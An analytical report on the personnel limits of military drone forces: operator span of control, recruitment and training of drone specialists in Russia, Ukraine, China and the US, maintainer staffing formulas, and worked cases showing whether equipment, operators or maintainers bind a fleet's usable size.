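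Chinese state television showed a far larger test in January 2026, in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. The military's own researchers ran the demonstration, and the footage cannot show how the swarm would perform under jamming or how many people prepared the launch.

Jamming is a particular danger because it can make many drones need help at once. If all ten drones in the earlier example lost their way at the same time, and each needed a minute of the operator's attention, the last would wait nine minutes. The average neglect time from a test without jamming would not reflect this delay. A forecaster should look for trials in which an enemy attacks the links, and count drones lost or idle while waiting as well as drones launched.

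Rules about the use of force also limit how many drones one operator can control. If a person must approve every attack, and each drone finds a possible target every 20 minutes that takes two minutes to assess, the span of control is 20/2 + 1, or 11. Software that prepares a clearer image of the target might raise this number, but only if it lets the operator decide faster without making more mistakes. Better navigation software would not raise it.

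### Recruitment in Russia, Ukraine and China

Russia has published unusually large plans for its Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drone units. Its personnel figures for 2026 refer to different stages between recruitment and service, much as equipment figures refer to different stages of procurement.

| Reported in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| March | More than 70,000 | Specialists to be trained during the year |
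| July | 78,800 | People to be recruited during the year |
| July | More than 8,000 | Specialists trained from January to June |
| July | About 40,000 | Service members who had joined the drone forces |
| November | 98.7% | Share of the selection plan completed |

Russia planned to train 70,000 drone specialists by December, according to Сухоруков (2026), *ВС РФ планируют подготовить 70 тыс. специалистов по беспилотникам*. RT's *Замглавы МО* (2026) reports that Deputy Defence Minister Alexei Krivoruchko told a defence ministry meeting in July that 8,000 had been trained in six months, or about 1,300 a month. To reach the target, Russia would have had to train more than 10,000 a month for the rest of the year, nearly eight times as many.

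DonPress' *В рф провалили план по беспилотным войскам* (2026) relays an analysis by the Conflict Intelligence Team, an independent group that investigates the Russian military. According to the analysis, the schedule required about 34,400 people by mid-year, so Russia had met less than a quarter of its target. The group blamed a general slowdown in military recruitment and a failed campaign to recruit students.

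However, two official statements suggest that recruitment went much better than training. On July 28 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said about 40,000 people had joined the drone forces, according to the state news agency РИА Новости's *Около 40 тысяч военных поступили на службу в войска беспилотных систем* (2026). In November another deputy defence minister, Viktor Goremykin, said 98.7 percent of the recruitment plan had been met, according to the agency's *План по отбору в войска беспилотных систем выполнили на 98,7%* (2026), which adds that the branch takes only contract soldiers.

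One possible explanation is that the mid-year figure of 34,400 was a target for recruits, like the annual figure of 78,800. Medvedev's 40,000 would then mean that recruitment was roughly on schedule but training was far behind. Another is that officials lowered the target. If the November percentage refers to the original 78,800, Russia had selected almost 77,800 people, which would have required adding nearly 38,000 in under four months after Medvedev spoke, or about 10,000 a month. Medvedev's total may also include soldiers who transferred from existing drone units and already knew the work.

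The safest figure for new specialists in the first half of the year is 8,000 on any of these readings. It may overstate the number of pilots, since "specialists" can include technicians. RT adds that the training centres prepare whole units as well as individuals, and that they practise on the equipment they will use. This takes longer than a flying course but produces units that are closer to ready for deployment.

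Students were a major part of the recruitment plan. About 58,000 of the 78,800 recruits were to come from a group that included students, people trained by DOSAAF (a state-backed organisation that teaches military skills to civilians), former members of aviation units and women with relevant training. *Moscow's Three University Pipelines for Drone War* (Panchokha, 2026) describes three routes by which universities supply the drone war.

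The Insider's *There's no catch* (2026) found at least 24 Russian defence ministry posts about recruitment events at schools and universities over six months, 13 of them in June. Students typically saw or tried out drones, then spoke by video to a soldier at the front, sometimes a former classmate. The ministry offered academic leave, benefits and bonuses for destroying Ukrainian equipment. According to dekoder's *Russland (zwangs-)rekrutiert Soldaten an Hochschulen* (2026), recruiters promised the equivalent of more than €50,000 for two semesters far from the front, and some students faced expulsion if they refused.

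Many refused anyway because they feared that the army would transfer them to assault units, as Orlova (2026) reported in July in *Russia Struggles to Staff New Drone Force as Military Recruitment Falters*. Dekoder found that many student recruits ended up as "cannon fodder". Such transfers would deprive the drone force of people it had recruited and give the next class of students more reason not to join. Money can attract applicants, but they have little reason to trust a promise about where they will serve if the army broke it for earlier recruits.

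Ukraine has more combat experience with drones than any other country, but it publishes less about its training totals. Its Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, opened a campaign in November 2025 to recruit 15,000 people, including engineers and support staff as well as pilots. That target doesn't measure how many operators Ukraine needs, because ordinary brigades have their own drone crews and the branch holds only a small part of the national total. New recruits complete about seven weeks of basic military training before they specialise. Courses for small drones commonly take a few more weeks, and pilots learn much of the job in their units.

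A short course is reasonable for a pilot who will fly one kind of drone beside experienced colleagues. Its length would be a poor basis for forecasting how fast a state without experienced pilots could build a force, because the first units would have to work out tactics as well as learn to fly.

There is very little evidence on China, whose military does not publish a count of its drone operators or the results of its courses. It could recruit from roughly a quarter of a million civilians who held drone pilot licenses by the end of 2024, but they would still need training in military radios, weapons and working under attack. A shortage of basic flying skill is therefore unlikely, but the number of licensed pilots is little help in estimating how many complete crews the military could field.

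### New American jobs and commands

The U.S. Army now trains drone specialists from the start of their careers. Its new 15X job, tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist, requires a 15-week course at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, after basic training. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that students learn to assemble, repair and fly small, medium and large drones, by day and night and against a mock enemy. By the end of August, 250 soldiers had graduated, and the Army expected 770 by the end of the year.

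That forecast looks realistic. The school was graduating about 30 soldiers a week, and 17 more classes of that size would bring the total to 760. At that rate, it would train about 1,500 a year. If graduates served as operators for four years on average, the number in service would eventually level off at around 6,000, by the same rule that limits a stock of drones.

Other soldiers will also fly drones. All new recruits get a basic introduction, and units run their own short courses. But the 2nd Cavalry Regiment's three-week course taught soldiers to build attack drones, while a 15X specialist may have to handle 30 types. Counting that course's graduates together with 15X graduates will overstate the number of people able to run a mixed force.

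The Army's robotics technician (job code 390A) is a more senior post. The first ten graduated at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, on October 2, 2026, after a 19-week course. They are warrant officers, a rank for technical experts, and will advise commanders of brigades and special forces groups. Lawrence (2026), in *Army Special Forces graduate first batch of Robotics Technician Integrators*, traces the idea to 2022, so the Army took about four years to produce its first ten. Candidates passed interviews, a psychological assessment and a test of coding and robotics. One already had nearly two decades of experience with drones.

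The US Army made robotics technician a separate job because special forces soldiers already had too much to learn. In *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*, Fletcher (2026) reports that the technicians program, build and repair robotic systems and fit them into combat plans. During their course, they had to build drones that could navigate without GPS or a radio link.

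Slayton (2026) reports in *Hundreds of soldiers transfer to newly created jobs in robotics and space* that on October 1 the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of posts for both jobs in "all applicable Army units". Filling those posts requires trained soldiers. Putting two technicians in each of 30 brigades, for example, would take 60 graduates. Training them in consecutive classes of ten would take more than two years, even if no graduates left the job or stayed behind to teach.

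The other services are making similar changes. In 2024, the Navy created an enlisted job, or rating, in robotics warfare (Correll, 2024, *Del Toro dubs robotics specialists next step in ‘truly hybrid’ fleet*). In October 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit was looking for about 100 drone pilots for its next competition and wanted to create a standing registry of operators from all the services (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*). A registry could help commanders find skilled operators, but it would not increase the number available.

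The largest proposed change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on September 30, 2026, and which is due to open on October 1, 2027. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a four-star command with some of the powers of a military service, intended to link the people who buy drones with those who use them. Until it opens, a team called Project Agincourt will test this way of working, led by Owen West, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth also announced new job specialties in every military department.

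The start date depends on Congress passing the necessary legislation. The initial money is supposed to come from a budget reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

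The Army ordered its component the day after Hegseth's speech. *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) calls it the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) calls it the Futures and Autonomy Command and reports that the Army is converting an existing headquarters. The Army has also ordered the creation of autonomous units, according to Aviation Week's *Debrief* (2026).

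None of these announcements should increase an estimate of trained operators in 2027. A new headquarters needs experienced staff, and some will come from units and schools that are already short of them. Over a longer period, the command could help by giving specialists a career path, so that they stay, and by agreeing on common courses across the services. Retention may matter as much as recruitment, since Air Force officials gave high retention as the main reason their shortage ended.

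### Why instructors limit growth

Fort Huachuca is short of training places rather than volunteers. The commander in charge of training told Nieberg that recruiters were "sending us people at the rate at which we can receive them". The school graduates 30 soldiers a week from a 15-week course, so it holds about 450 students at a time. To double its output without shortening the course, the Army would need places for another 450, with the instructors, drones, repair benches and airspace to train them.

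Instructors are the slowest of these to add because they come from the same small group of skilled operators that units want. A school with ten instructors who each teach six students per course would supply 240 operators in four courses if it sent every graduate to a unit. If it instead kept ten of the first 60 graduates as instructors, it would supply 50 operators from that course and 120 from each of the next three, for a total of 410. It would make up for the loss of those ten graduates by the end of the second course.

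In practice the gain would be smaller, because a new graduate is rarely as good a teacher as an experienced operator. Still, commanders can slow the growth of the whole force by taking every graduate for urgent missions. The Army has not done this with its first ten robotics technicians, one of whom is already teaching the next class.

Training schools are harder to staff in a war, because experienced operators are most valuable at the front and some die there. An instructor who has been away from the fighting for a year may also be teaching tactics that no longer work. Armies therefore need to rotate people between schools and combat units, which requires more operators than either would need alone. Staff at Fort Huachuca revise the course for every class, which takes time they could otherwise spend with students.

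Shortening the course is the quickest way to raise the number of graduates, but it moves part of the training to the units. If a school cuts a 15-week course to 10 weeks, the same instructors can train 50 percent more people a year. If each graduate then needs five weeks of teaching from an experienced crew, the force gains little and interrupts that crew's missions. Forecasters should count operators from the date their unit accepts them as qualified, not from graduation.

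### Whether autonomy will end the shortage

Many advocates of autonomy expect software to remove the need for large numbers of pilots, and there is good reason to expect some reduction. The Swarmer unit cut its staff by two-thirds for a three-drone mission. A drone that guides itself through the last few hundred metres also takes less skill to fly, so training could be shorter even if every drone still had its own operator.

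Staffing needs have fallen more slowly in the past than such examples suggest. According to Kwast, the number of people needed to fly one large drone fell from 13 when the Predator began operations in the 1990s to ten in 2018, a reduction of less than a quarter in about two decades. Today's software is far more capable, so the next reduction should come faster, but drones now also face jamming and air defences that the early Predators rarely met.

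Autonomy also creates work that pilots never did, such as loading new software, checking that it recognises the right targets and changing it when the enemy adapts. In *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief thinks autonomy requires more than drone pilots and mechanics. The 390A course is evidence that the Army takes this need seriously, but it is weaker evidence of how many such people a force needs, because ten graduates are few and some of their work may have existed before without a job title.

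Autonomy will most likely make staff shortages smaller but harder to fix. A unit that replaced 100 pilots with 15 supervisors and five technicians would cut its staff by 80 percent. But if a pilot needs a few weeks of training and a technician needs 19 weeks on top of years of experience, losing two technicians could hurt the unit more than losing 20 pilots would have. An army could train thousands of new pilots within months of a war starting, but it would largely have to fight with the technicians it already had.

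Commanders may also use the operators freed by software to fly more drones. If software let each operator handle three times as many drones and the army then bought three times as many, it would need the same number of operators. A forecaster should reduce the staffing estimate only after ordinary units have operated more drones with the same number of people while being jammed. The count should include the technicians who prepare and update the software, since a trial that counts only pilots will overstate the reduction in staff per drone.

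## Estimating how many maintainers and support staff are needed

Pilots and sensor operators are a small part of the workforce needed to operate a large military drone. Other people fuel, arm, inspect and repair the aircraft, maintain its ground stations and analyze its camera footage. Replacing every pilot with software would leave most of those jobs in place.

### Staff for one continuous patrol

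A continuous patrol, which keeps one aircraft over an area day and night, generally takes three aircraft in the region and a fourth at home for training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* quotes an Air Force spokesman, speaking before the Predator retired in 2018, who said each Predator or Reaper patrol needed about 170 people. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives a partial breakdown for 2012 from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Each Predator patrol needed 76 maintainers and 52 analysts. Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the staff, or about 25 people at most.

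A newer and more detailed chart, The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), lists 212 people.

| Work | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft and operating its sensors | 28 | 13% |
| Coordinating missions | 10 | 5% |
| Maintaining aircraft and ground equipment | 77 | 36% |
| Analysing video and signals | 42 | 20% |
| Weapons and tactics | 16 | 8% |
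| Leadership | 39 | 18% |

Removing all 28 pilots and sensor operators would still leave 184 people. Of the 77 maintainers, 55 work where the aircraft take off and land. The other 22 appear to look after control stations and the analysts' equipment, which a more autonomous aircraft would still use.

The two breakdowns give nearly the same number of maintainers, so that figure is fairly reliable. The 2015 total may be higher because it counts leaders and specialists more broadly, rather than because staffing grew.

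The figures for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance aircraft that flies much higher, are harder to reconcile. The Defense Science Board counted 108 maintainers and 96 analysts per patrol. The Air Force spokesman gave a total of about 260, including some 160 analysts, which leaves only about 100 people for all other jobs, including maintenance. The two sources must have counted at different times or defined "analyst" differently. The spokesman also warned against comparing the aircraft directly, because a Global Hawk collects far more information for people to process.

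Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* describes a period when the Air Force flew 60 Predator and Reaper patrols at once, with support from more than 30 career fields. At 170 to 212 people per patrol, that would take between 10,000 and 13,000 people.

More recent estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), updated in May 2025, measure staffing per squadron rather than per patrol. CBO converts air squadrons to a standard size of 12 aircraft and counts each squadron's own people, its supporting units and its share of administrative staff. At four aircraft per patrol, 12 aircraft could sustain three patrols, so analysts have to convert one measure to the other before comparing them. CBO leaves out future types of military unit that do not appear in the Pentagon's budget documents.

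Research on drone staffing has focused on who should fly the aircraft. Norton (2016), in *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations*, estimated that the Air Force could save about $94 million over its five-year budget plan by giving civilians some launch, recovery and transit work. Norton recommended further studies of maintenance and intelligence staff, who make up more than half of a patrol's workforce.

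### Gray Eagle and Apache companies

In Breaking Defense's *‘Unmanned’ drones take too many humans to operate, says top Army aviator*, Maj. Gen. Michael McCurry, who then ran the U.S. Army's aviation school, compared the size of drone and helicopter units. An Army company flying the Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, had 135 or more people, while one flying Apache attack helicopters had just over 30. McCurry called it "kind of a paradox" that the uncrewed units were larger.

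The Gray Eagle needs a runway, a fixed ground station, typically two operators per aircraft, and people to maintain it and study hours of sensor data. A large unit is easier for an enemy to find because it has more vehicles and emits more radio signals. It also needs more cargo aircraft to move and more fuel to operate.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because the two companies do not contain the same jobs. An Apache battalion keeps many of its mechanics in a separate maintenance company, while a Gray Eagle company has its own repairers, according to the U.S. Army's *Aviation Soldiers usher in a new era of warfare*. In the company that article covers, soldiers did 90 percent of the maintenance, but the standard across the fleet was an even split between soldiers and contractors. A typical company's headcount therefore leaves out contractors who do much of the maintenance. The Gray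 Eagle clearly takes a lot of people, but the fourfold difference is not a ratio of staff per aircraft or per hour flown.

Army leaders now want to avoid such large units. In May 2025 Gen. Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, told Congress that the Army could not spare 150 people to run drones from an airfield when two or three could fly one from the back of a truck, The Washington Times (2025) reported. But much of the reduction in staff comes from doing a smaller job, because a drone launched from a truck cannot carry the same sensors and weapons as a Gray Eagle or stay up as long.

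### Calculating the number of maintainers

The number of maintainers depends on how much the aircraft fly as well as how many there are. For each aircraft:

Maintainers = R × F / P

Here R is the hours of maintenance needed per flight hour, F is the aircraft's flight hours per month, and P is the productive hours each maintainer works per month. P is well below the hours a person is on duty, because of leave, training, paperwork and waiting for parts. The table uses assumed values of 10 for R and 100 for P.

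| Flight hours per aircraft per month | Maintainers per aircraft | Maintainers for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 30 | 3 | 300 |
| 150 | 15 | 1,500 |

The Reaper figures suggest that an R of 10 is reasonable for a large drone. One continuous patrol provides about 720 hours on station in a 30-day month. If each of the 55 maintainers at the airfield did 100 hours of productive work that month, they would spend 7.6 hours on maintenance for every hour on station. The ratio per flight hour would be a little lower, because the aircraft also flies to and from its patrol area, but it would rise if the maintainers worked longer hours.

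The formula underestimates staffing for aircraft that seldom fly. Stored aircraft still need inspections, software updates and new batteries, and a base needs a minimum crew however few flights it launches. Suppose a base with 20 aircraft flies each of them two hours a month. The formula gives four maintainers. But if the base must be able to launch at any time, and safe work on fuel, engines, electronics and weapons takes six people on every shift, it needs about 29 maintainers, because filling one post around the clock takes 4.8 people working 35 hours a week each.

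Like operators, maintainers can work longer hours for a few weeks, which reduces the number needed. If each worked 200 productive hours a month, 7.5 maintainers could keep an aircraft flying 150 hours a month.

### The plan for Collaborative Combat Aircraft

An Air Force spokesperson said staffing for its uncrewed jets would be "an order of magnitude lower" than in traditional fighter or drone units, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse' to Teach Pilots*. The spokesperson added that the new unit would not follow the model of "more aircraft equals more personnel". The main reason is the plan to keep the jets in flyable storage, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *DAF begins ground testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*.

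In peacetime, the minimum crew of 29 could do the flight-related maintenance on 145 aircraft that each flew two hours a month, so the Air Force could add many aircraft to a base before it needed more maintainers. In a war, the same 145 aircraft, each flying 150 hours a month, would need 2,175 maintainers. Even if the new designs cut maintenance per flight hour by 90%, the aircraft would need about 218 maintainers, more than seven times the peacetime crew.

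There is good reason to think the new aircraft will need less work than the Predator did. The Defense Science Board blamed the older drones' large staffs partly on the military's decisions to rush demonstration models into wars, use them in ways their designers had not intended, and add people to work around the problems. The Air Force has thought about upkeep much earlier this time. Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, who directed its force design work, wanted the aircraft to fly for hundreds of hours without significant attention from maintainers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Needs to Work Now on How to Sustain CCAs*.

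An aircraft that met this goal, with 300 hours between major maintenance jobs, could fly at the wartime rate for two months before it needed major maintenance. It would still need fuel, weapons and a quick inspection between flights. The Air Force could fight a short war with few repairers, but in a longer one many aircraft would need major maintenance in the same few weeks.

Trials so far have covered only the easy part of maintaining autonomous systems. After the April 2026 exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, Anduril said its YFQ-44A had needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days of training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. However, an official photograph shows Anduril's technicians working on the aircraft beside the airmen, and the aircraft returned to the company's site after about a week. The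 airmen had presumably maintained other aircraft before, so a recruit would need more than a few days of training.

In a second exercise that summer, at Creech Air Force Base, Air Force personnel took over more of the fuelling, arming and repair work. On some days the YFQ-44A flew several times. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* concludes that it is still unclear how many people are needed to keep a large fleet fighting. One week with a prototype cannot settle this, because parts that fail every few hundred hours will rarely fail in such a short trial.

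The Air Force also plans to combine jobs. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of official U.S. Air Force slides, states that maintenance personnel will launch the aircraft and refers to "Multi-Capable Airmen", who can each do several kinds of work. A Reaper patrol has four pilots and four sensor operators just for takeoff and landing, so giving this work to maintainers would eliminate eight jobs but increase the maintainers' workload. Broader training could reduce staffing further by shrinking the minimum crew. If three people on each shift could do the work of six specialists, the base would need about 15 people instead of 29.

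On October 21, 2026, Lt. Gen. Linda Hurry, the head of Air Force Materiel Command, said that "we're just starting to develop the sustainment framework" for the Air Force's CCA drones. *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026) reports that Hurry considered this an early start to planning upkeep. It is early relative to the first operational unit, expected around 2029, but the Air Force had awarded production contracts four months before she spoke, and by then designers had already chosen many of the parts that maintainers will have to replace.

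The number of different designs will also affect staffing, because each additional type can need its own spares, tools and training. In war games run by the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, players used 16 variants of the aircraft, though that number was not a purchase plan and only two designs are in production. If all 16 had different engines, a base that kept two spares of each would store 32. With a shared engine, it might need fewer than ten. Retired Col. Mark Gunzinger, who wrote the study, also wanted the variants to share refuelling equipment, weapons and loading equipment.

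According to TWZ, Gunzinger also suggested that a crew under threat of attack could push a broken aircraft off the side of the runway instead of repairing it, particularly if it was a cheap model built for only 10 to 20 flights. This would reduce the number of maintainers needed but use up aircraft. Suppose a base has 100 aircraft, each flies once a day, and one flight in 50 ends with a fault that the crew won't repair. After 30 days about 55 would be left, even if the enemy shot down none. The policy works only if factories can replace aircraft as fast as crews discard them.

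Lee Levy, a former commander of the Air Force Sustainment Center, doubts that the Air Force would throw the aircraft away. At a conference covered in Aviation Week's *Industry, Government Not Ready For MilAir MRO Demand*, he predicted that after spending billions of dollars the military would try to extend their lives, as it has with the B-52 bomber. The Air Force has also said that it intends to reuse the aircraft. Workforce estimates should therefore include staff at depots, the large workshops that do major overhauls, as well as the small crews at forward bases.

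### Shortages of maintainers

The people who would do this work are already scarce. Hurry said the Air Force Sustainment Center, which runs the depots, was about 2,600 people short. Her whole command had about 8,200 vacancies, including jobs for maintainers, engineers and contracting staff. The Air Force also had a $14 billion gap in spare parts. The two shortages make each other worse, because a mechanic who lacks a part may take it from another aircraft and so do the job twice.

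At the same conference as Levy, the industry consultant Tim Garnett said of the coming demand for repairs, "We are not ready", and argued that money alone would not solve the problem. Warren Berry, once the Air Force's top logistics officer, doubted that the military and industry together could handle a surge. Both now work as consultants and could benefit from more spending on maintenance, but the vacancies Hurry described support their concerns.

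In other aircraft fleets, a small gap in skills can reduce readiness. *Military Readiness* (Maurer, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, reports that only two available technicians could do one type of work on the B-2 bomber. Managers of the C-130J transport had trouble hiring and keeping skilled depot workers. That aircraft met its readiness goal in only one of the ten years to fiscal 2024, though staffing was not the only cause. For the Navy's EA-18G, private employers offered trained maintainers better pay, and their less experienced replacements needed more training, so filling a vacancy did not immediately restore the lost skill.

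Training times depend on how much of the work a person has to learn. An experienced mechanic may need only days to learn the routine checks on a new drone, as happened at Edwards. The Army's 15-week course turns a recruit into someone who can fly and repair several small types. A depot worker who rebuilds engines or stealth coatings typically needs years of practice. A state can therefore expand its launch crews within months, but its capacity for major repairs will probably grow much more slowly.

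### Repair and preparation of small drones

The Army's now-retired Shadow drone was large enough to need separate operators and repairers. One soldier can both fly and maintain the smaller models that followed, so the Army has merged the two jobs into its 15X specialty, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). DVIDS's *New training, new tech, new aircraft will define Army Aviation’s future* reports that these soldiers also learn to make parts and advise commanders.

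Merging the jobs reduces the time people spend waiting for one another, but it does not remove the work. If a soldier has 100 productive hours a month and spends 25 of them on repairs, 75 are left for flying. A unit that needs 300 flying hours a month would need four soldiers rather than three. The article in Small Wars Journal urges the Army to watch for burnout when it combines specialties.

The new specialists are also spread thinly. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Dominance in Contact* (2025) describes a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division in which only one company had trained drone operators and maintainers, and that company had to teach the infantry units around it. Housing partly limits the school that trains 15X soldiers. Its commander told Task & Purpose that the school was filling all its barracks beds. About two-thirds of the first group were recruits, and the rest were soldiers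 moving from other jobs, mainly the old operator and repairer specialties. Transfers from those specialties give the Army's existing drone staff new skills but don't add to their number.

American units often lack the right to repair what they own. At an Army meeting in February 2026, a soldier described sending broken drones back to their makers and being told that the warranty did not cover the damage. The U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* also reports contracts that forbid soldiers from doing even basic maintenance or restrict where they can do it. Under such a contract, training more repairers would not return any drones to service sooner unless the Army also bought the repair manuals, software access and parts.

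One-way drones need no repairs between flights, so the formula based on flight hours does not apply to them. Before launch, somebody has to check the drone, load its software, set its radio frequencies, charge the battery and attach the explosive. If this preparation takes one hour per drone, an army that launches 500,000 a month needs 500,000 hours of work, or 5,000 people at 100 productive hours each month. Many Ukrainian strike teams include an engineer who does part of this work, so adding all 5,000 to the number of operators would count some people twice.

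Charging batteries for reusable quadcopters adds a lot of work. A quadcopter that flies 20 times a day needs 20 charged batteries, and at 90 minutes per charge, two chargers would have to run for 15 hours. That takes a generator, fuel and someone to watch for damaged cells, which can catch fire. Armed drones also need safe storage and people trained to handle explosives. Autonomous flight does not reduce any of this work.

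There is little public evidence on how many people Ukraine, Russia or China employ in drone workshops. Ukraine and Russia make so many small drones that replacing a damaged one is often easier than repairing it, but their units still modify new drones to keep up with jamming. If a modification took half an hour per drone, the army in the example above would need 2,500 more people for as long as factories kept sending drones that needed it.

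### Uncrewed vessels

Removing the crew from a ship also removes the people who would repair it at sea. The Navy already struggles to do this work on crewed ships. In a GAO survey that Maurer cites, 63 percent of executive officers, who are second-in-command of their ships, said it was moderately to extremely difficult to complete repairs under way with the sailors they had. The backlog of repairs serious enough to limit missions grew by about 8 percent in fiscal 2023.

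Repairs to an uncrewed vessel have to wait until it returns to port. If each day of a 30-day patrol adds ten hours of repair work, the vessel returns needing 300 hours. A shore team of 15, each working ten hours a day, would finish in two days if it had the parts. The same team could look after several vessels if they came back at different times, so the Navy would probably need fewer people in total. But a fault that a sailor could have fixed in an hour might end the patrol or leave the vessel adrift. Designers can reduce that risk by adding spare pumps, generators and radios, but the shore team then has more equipment to maintain.

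No navy appears to have published a tested ratio of maintainers to vessels for medium or large uncrewed vessels. The U.S. Navy's plan to lease up to 65 of them could make that ratio even harder to find. If the owners handle maintenance, the Navy's personnel figures will leave out workers the vessels still depend on.

### Video analysis and self-diagnosis

Software could reduce support work mainly by scanning video to flag what matters and by monitoring an aircraft's condition so that maintainers spend less time looking for faults. The Defense Science Board recommended both in 2012.

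Video analysis offers the clearer saving in staff. Software does not tire, and today's AI models can interpret images far better than those of 2012. If software halved the number of people needed to handle the video and signals from a Reaper patrol, the staff of 212 would fall by 21, or about 10 percent. The real saving would probably be smaller. Analysts were struggling to keep up with the growth in data even when a patrol had 52 of them, so some of the software's work would be on footage that nobody had time to watch. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft on an air-to-air mission would need few video analysts, so its staffing depends much more on maintenance.

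The Air Force already uses a tool called PANDA to predict which parts will fail. Hurry said that linking its predictions to the supply system would make better use of maintainers' time. If finding faults takes three of every ten maintenance hours and software eliminates all three, an aircraft flying 150 hours a month would need 10.5 maintainers instead of 15. A person would still have to open the panel and replace the part, and the prediction is of little use if the part is not in stock.

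Even optimistic assumptions leave a large workforce. If software halved the number of pilots, sensor operators and analysts on a Reaper patrol and cut maintenance staff by a fifth, the total would fall by 24 percent, from 212 people to about 162. Deeper cuts would require a different aircraft or a different way of using it. McCurry said that an analysis of 123 tasks of an Army air cavalry squadron, by the research organisation MITRE, found that machines could not do them all autonomously and probably would not by 2040. That date deserves little weight because AI has advanced so much since he spoke, but software that makes better decisions still cannot change a tire or load a missile. Replacing the people who do that work would require ground robots, which would need their own maintainers.

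## Combining the estimates to find the limit that binds

Equipment, operators and maintainers each limit the usable size of a force. The lowest of these limits is the binding one, and the two cases below show how to find it. They use documented figures where these exist and illustrative inputs elsewhere.

### A fleet of reusable combat drones

Suppose an air force receives 100 combat drones a year for five years and loses none. It starts with no maintainers for them. Each year 300 qualify, and 10 percent of those already in the job leave. After n years the number of maintainers is:

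M = 300 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

| Year | Aircraft | Maintainers | Aircraft supported at five maintainers each | Aircraft supported at two each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 60 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 570 | 114 | 285 |
| 3 | 300 | 813 | 163 | 407 |
| 4 | 400 | 1,032 | 206 | 516 |
| 5 | 500 | 1,229 | 246 | 614 |

If each aircraft needs five maintainers, the supply of maintainers limits the force from the first year, and by the fifth the air force has 254 aircraft it cannot support. If each needs two, the number of aircraft is the limit throughout, and all 500 are usable. The limit switches from aircraft to maintainers at about 2.5 maintainers per aircraft. Both results assume that every aircraft works and that there are enough operators. If only 80 percent of the aircraft worked, the usable force would fall to 400 at two maintainers each, but would still be 246 at five each.

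The delivery figures match the U.S. Air Force's target for Collaborative Combat Aircraft if deliveries are spread evenly from 2028 to 2032. The Air Force has not published how many maintainers it will take on for these aircraft, so the figures of 300 and 10 percent remain illustrative.

The number of maintainers per aircraft is partly documented. A Reaper patrol in 2015 had 77 maintainers, or roughly 19 per aircraft. If the order-of-magnitude cut in staffing that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported for the new jets applied equally to maintainers, each jet would need about two, and the number of aircraft would be the binding limit.

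However, by the maintainer formula, with the values assumed earlier, two maintainers per aircraft are enough for only 20 flight hours a month, and five for 50. At the wartime rate of 150 hours, each aircraft would need 15, so 1,229 maintainers could keep only about 82 aircraft flying. The air force could therefore have 500 usable aircraft in peacetime but only a sixth as many in a long war. If the new designs cut maintenance per flight hour by 90 percent, each aircraft would need 1.5 maintainers at the wartime rate, and all 500 would be usable. The number of maintenance hours per flight hour is therefore the most valuable fact an analyst could learn about this fleet.

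The result could change if Congress paid for only about 33 aircraft a year, as in the fiscal 2027 request. The Air Force would then have about 165 after five years, and the number of aircraft would be the binding limit at either peacetime ratio. DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force also wants 100 Massed Modular Aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032. If the same maintainers had to look after both fleets, with two maintainers per aircraft, they could support only 614 of the 1,000 aircraft.

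### A one-way drone force

A second state receives 10,000 one-way drones a month, and each stays useful for 12 months. By the long-run stock rule, it can hold at most 120,000. When war begins, it has 1,000 crews, each able to launch 60 drones a month, or three a day for 20 days. Together they launch 60,000 a month while 10,000 arrive, so the stock lasts:

120,000 / (60,000 − 10,000) = 2.4 months

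The number of crews limits launches for the first 2.4 months, during which the crews launch 144,000 drones. After that, factory output limits launches to 10,000 a month. About 167 crews can handle that many, so the other 833 have nothing to fly.

Expanding production would come too late to prevent the drop. If deliveries grew by 10 percent a month, close to Ukraine's average in its fastest years, they would take about 19 months to reach 60,000 a month. To keep every crew busy until then, the state would need to start with about 630,000 drones in stock, more than five times what it has.

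Real delivery rates give very different results. American firms delivered roughly 4,500 small attack drones a month in the summer of 2026. At that rate the stock could not exceed 54,000, and 1,000 crews would use it up in just under a month. After that, new deliveries would supply enough drones for 75 crews. Ukraine's expected output of about 500,000 a month would take more than 8,300 such crews to launch, so a force with only 1,000 would accumulate drones as long as production continued. The number of crews and their launch rate are illustrative in both examples, because neither country publishes them.

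### Which inputs change the result

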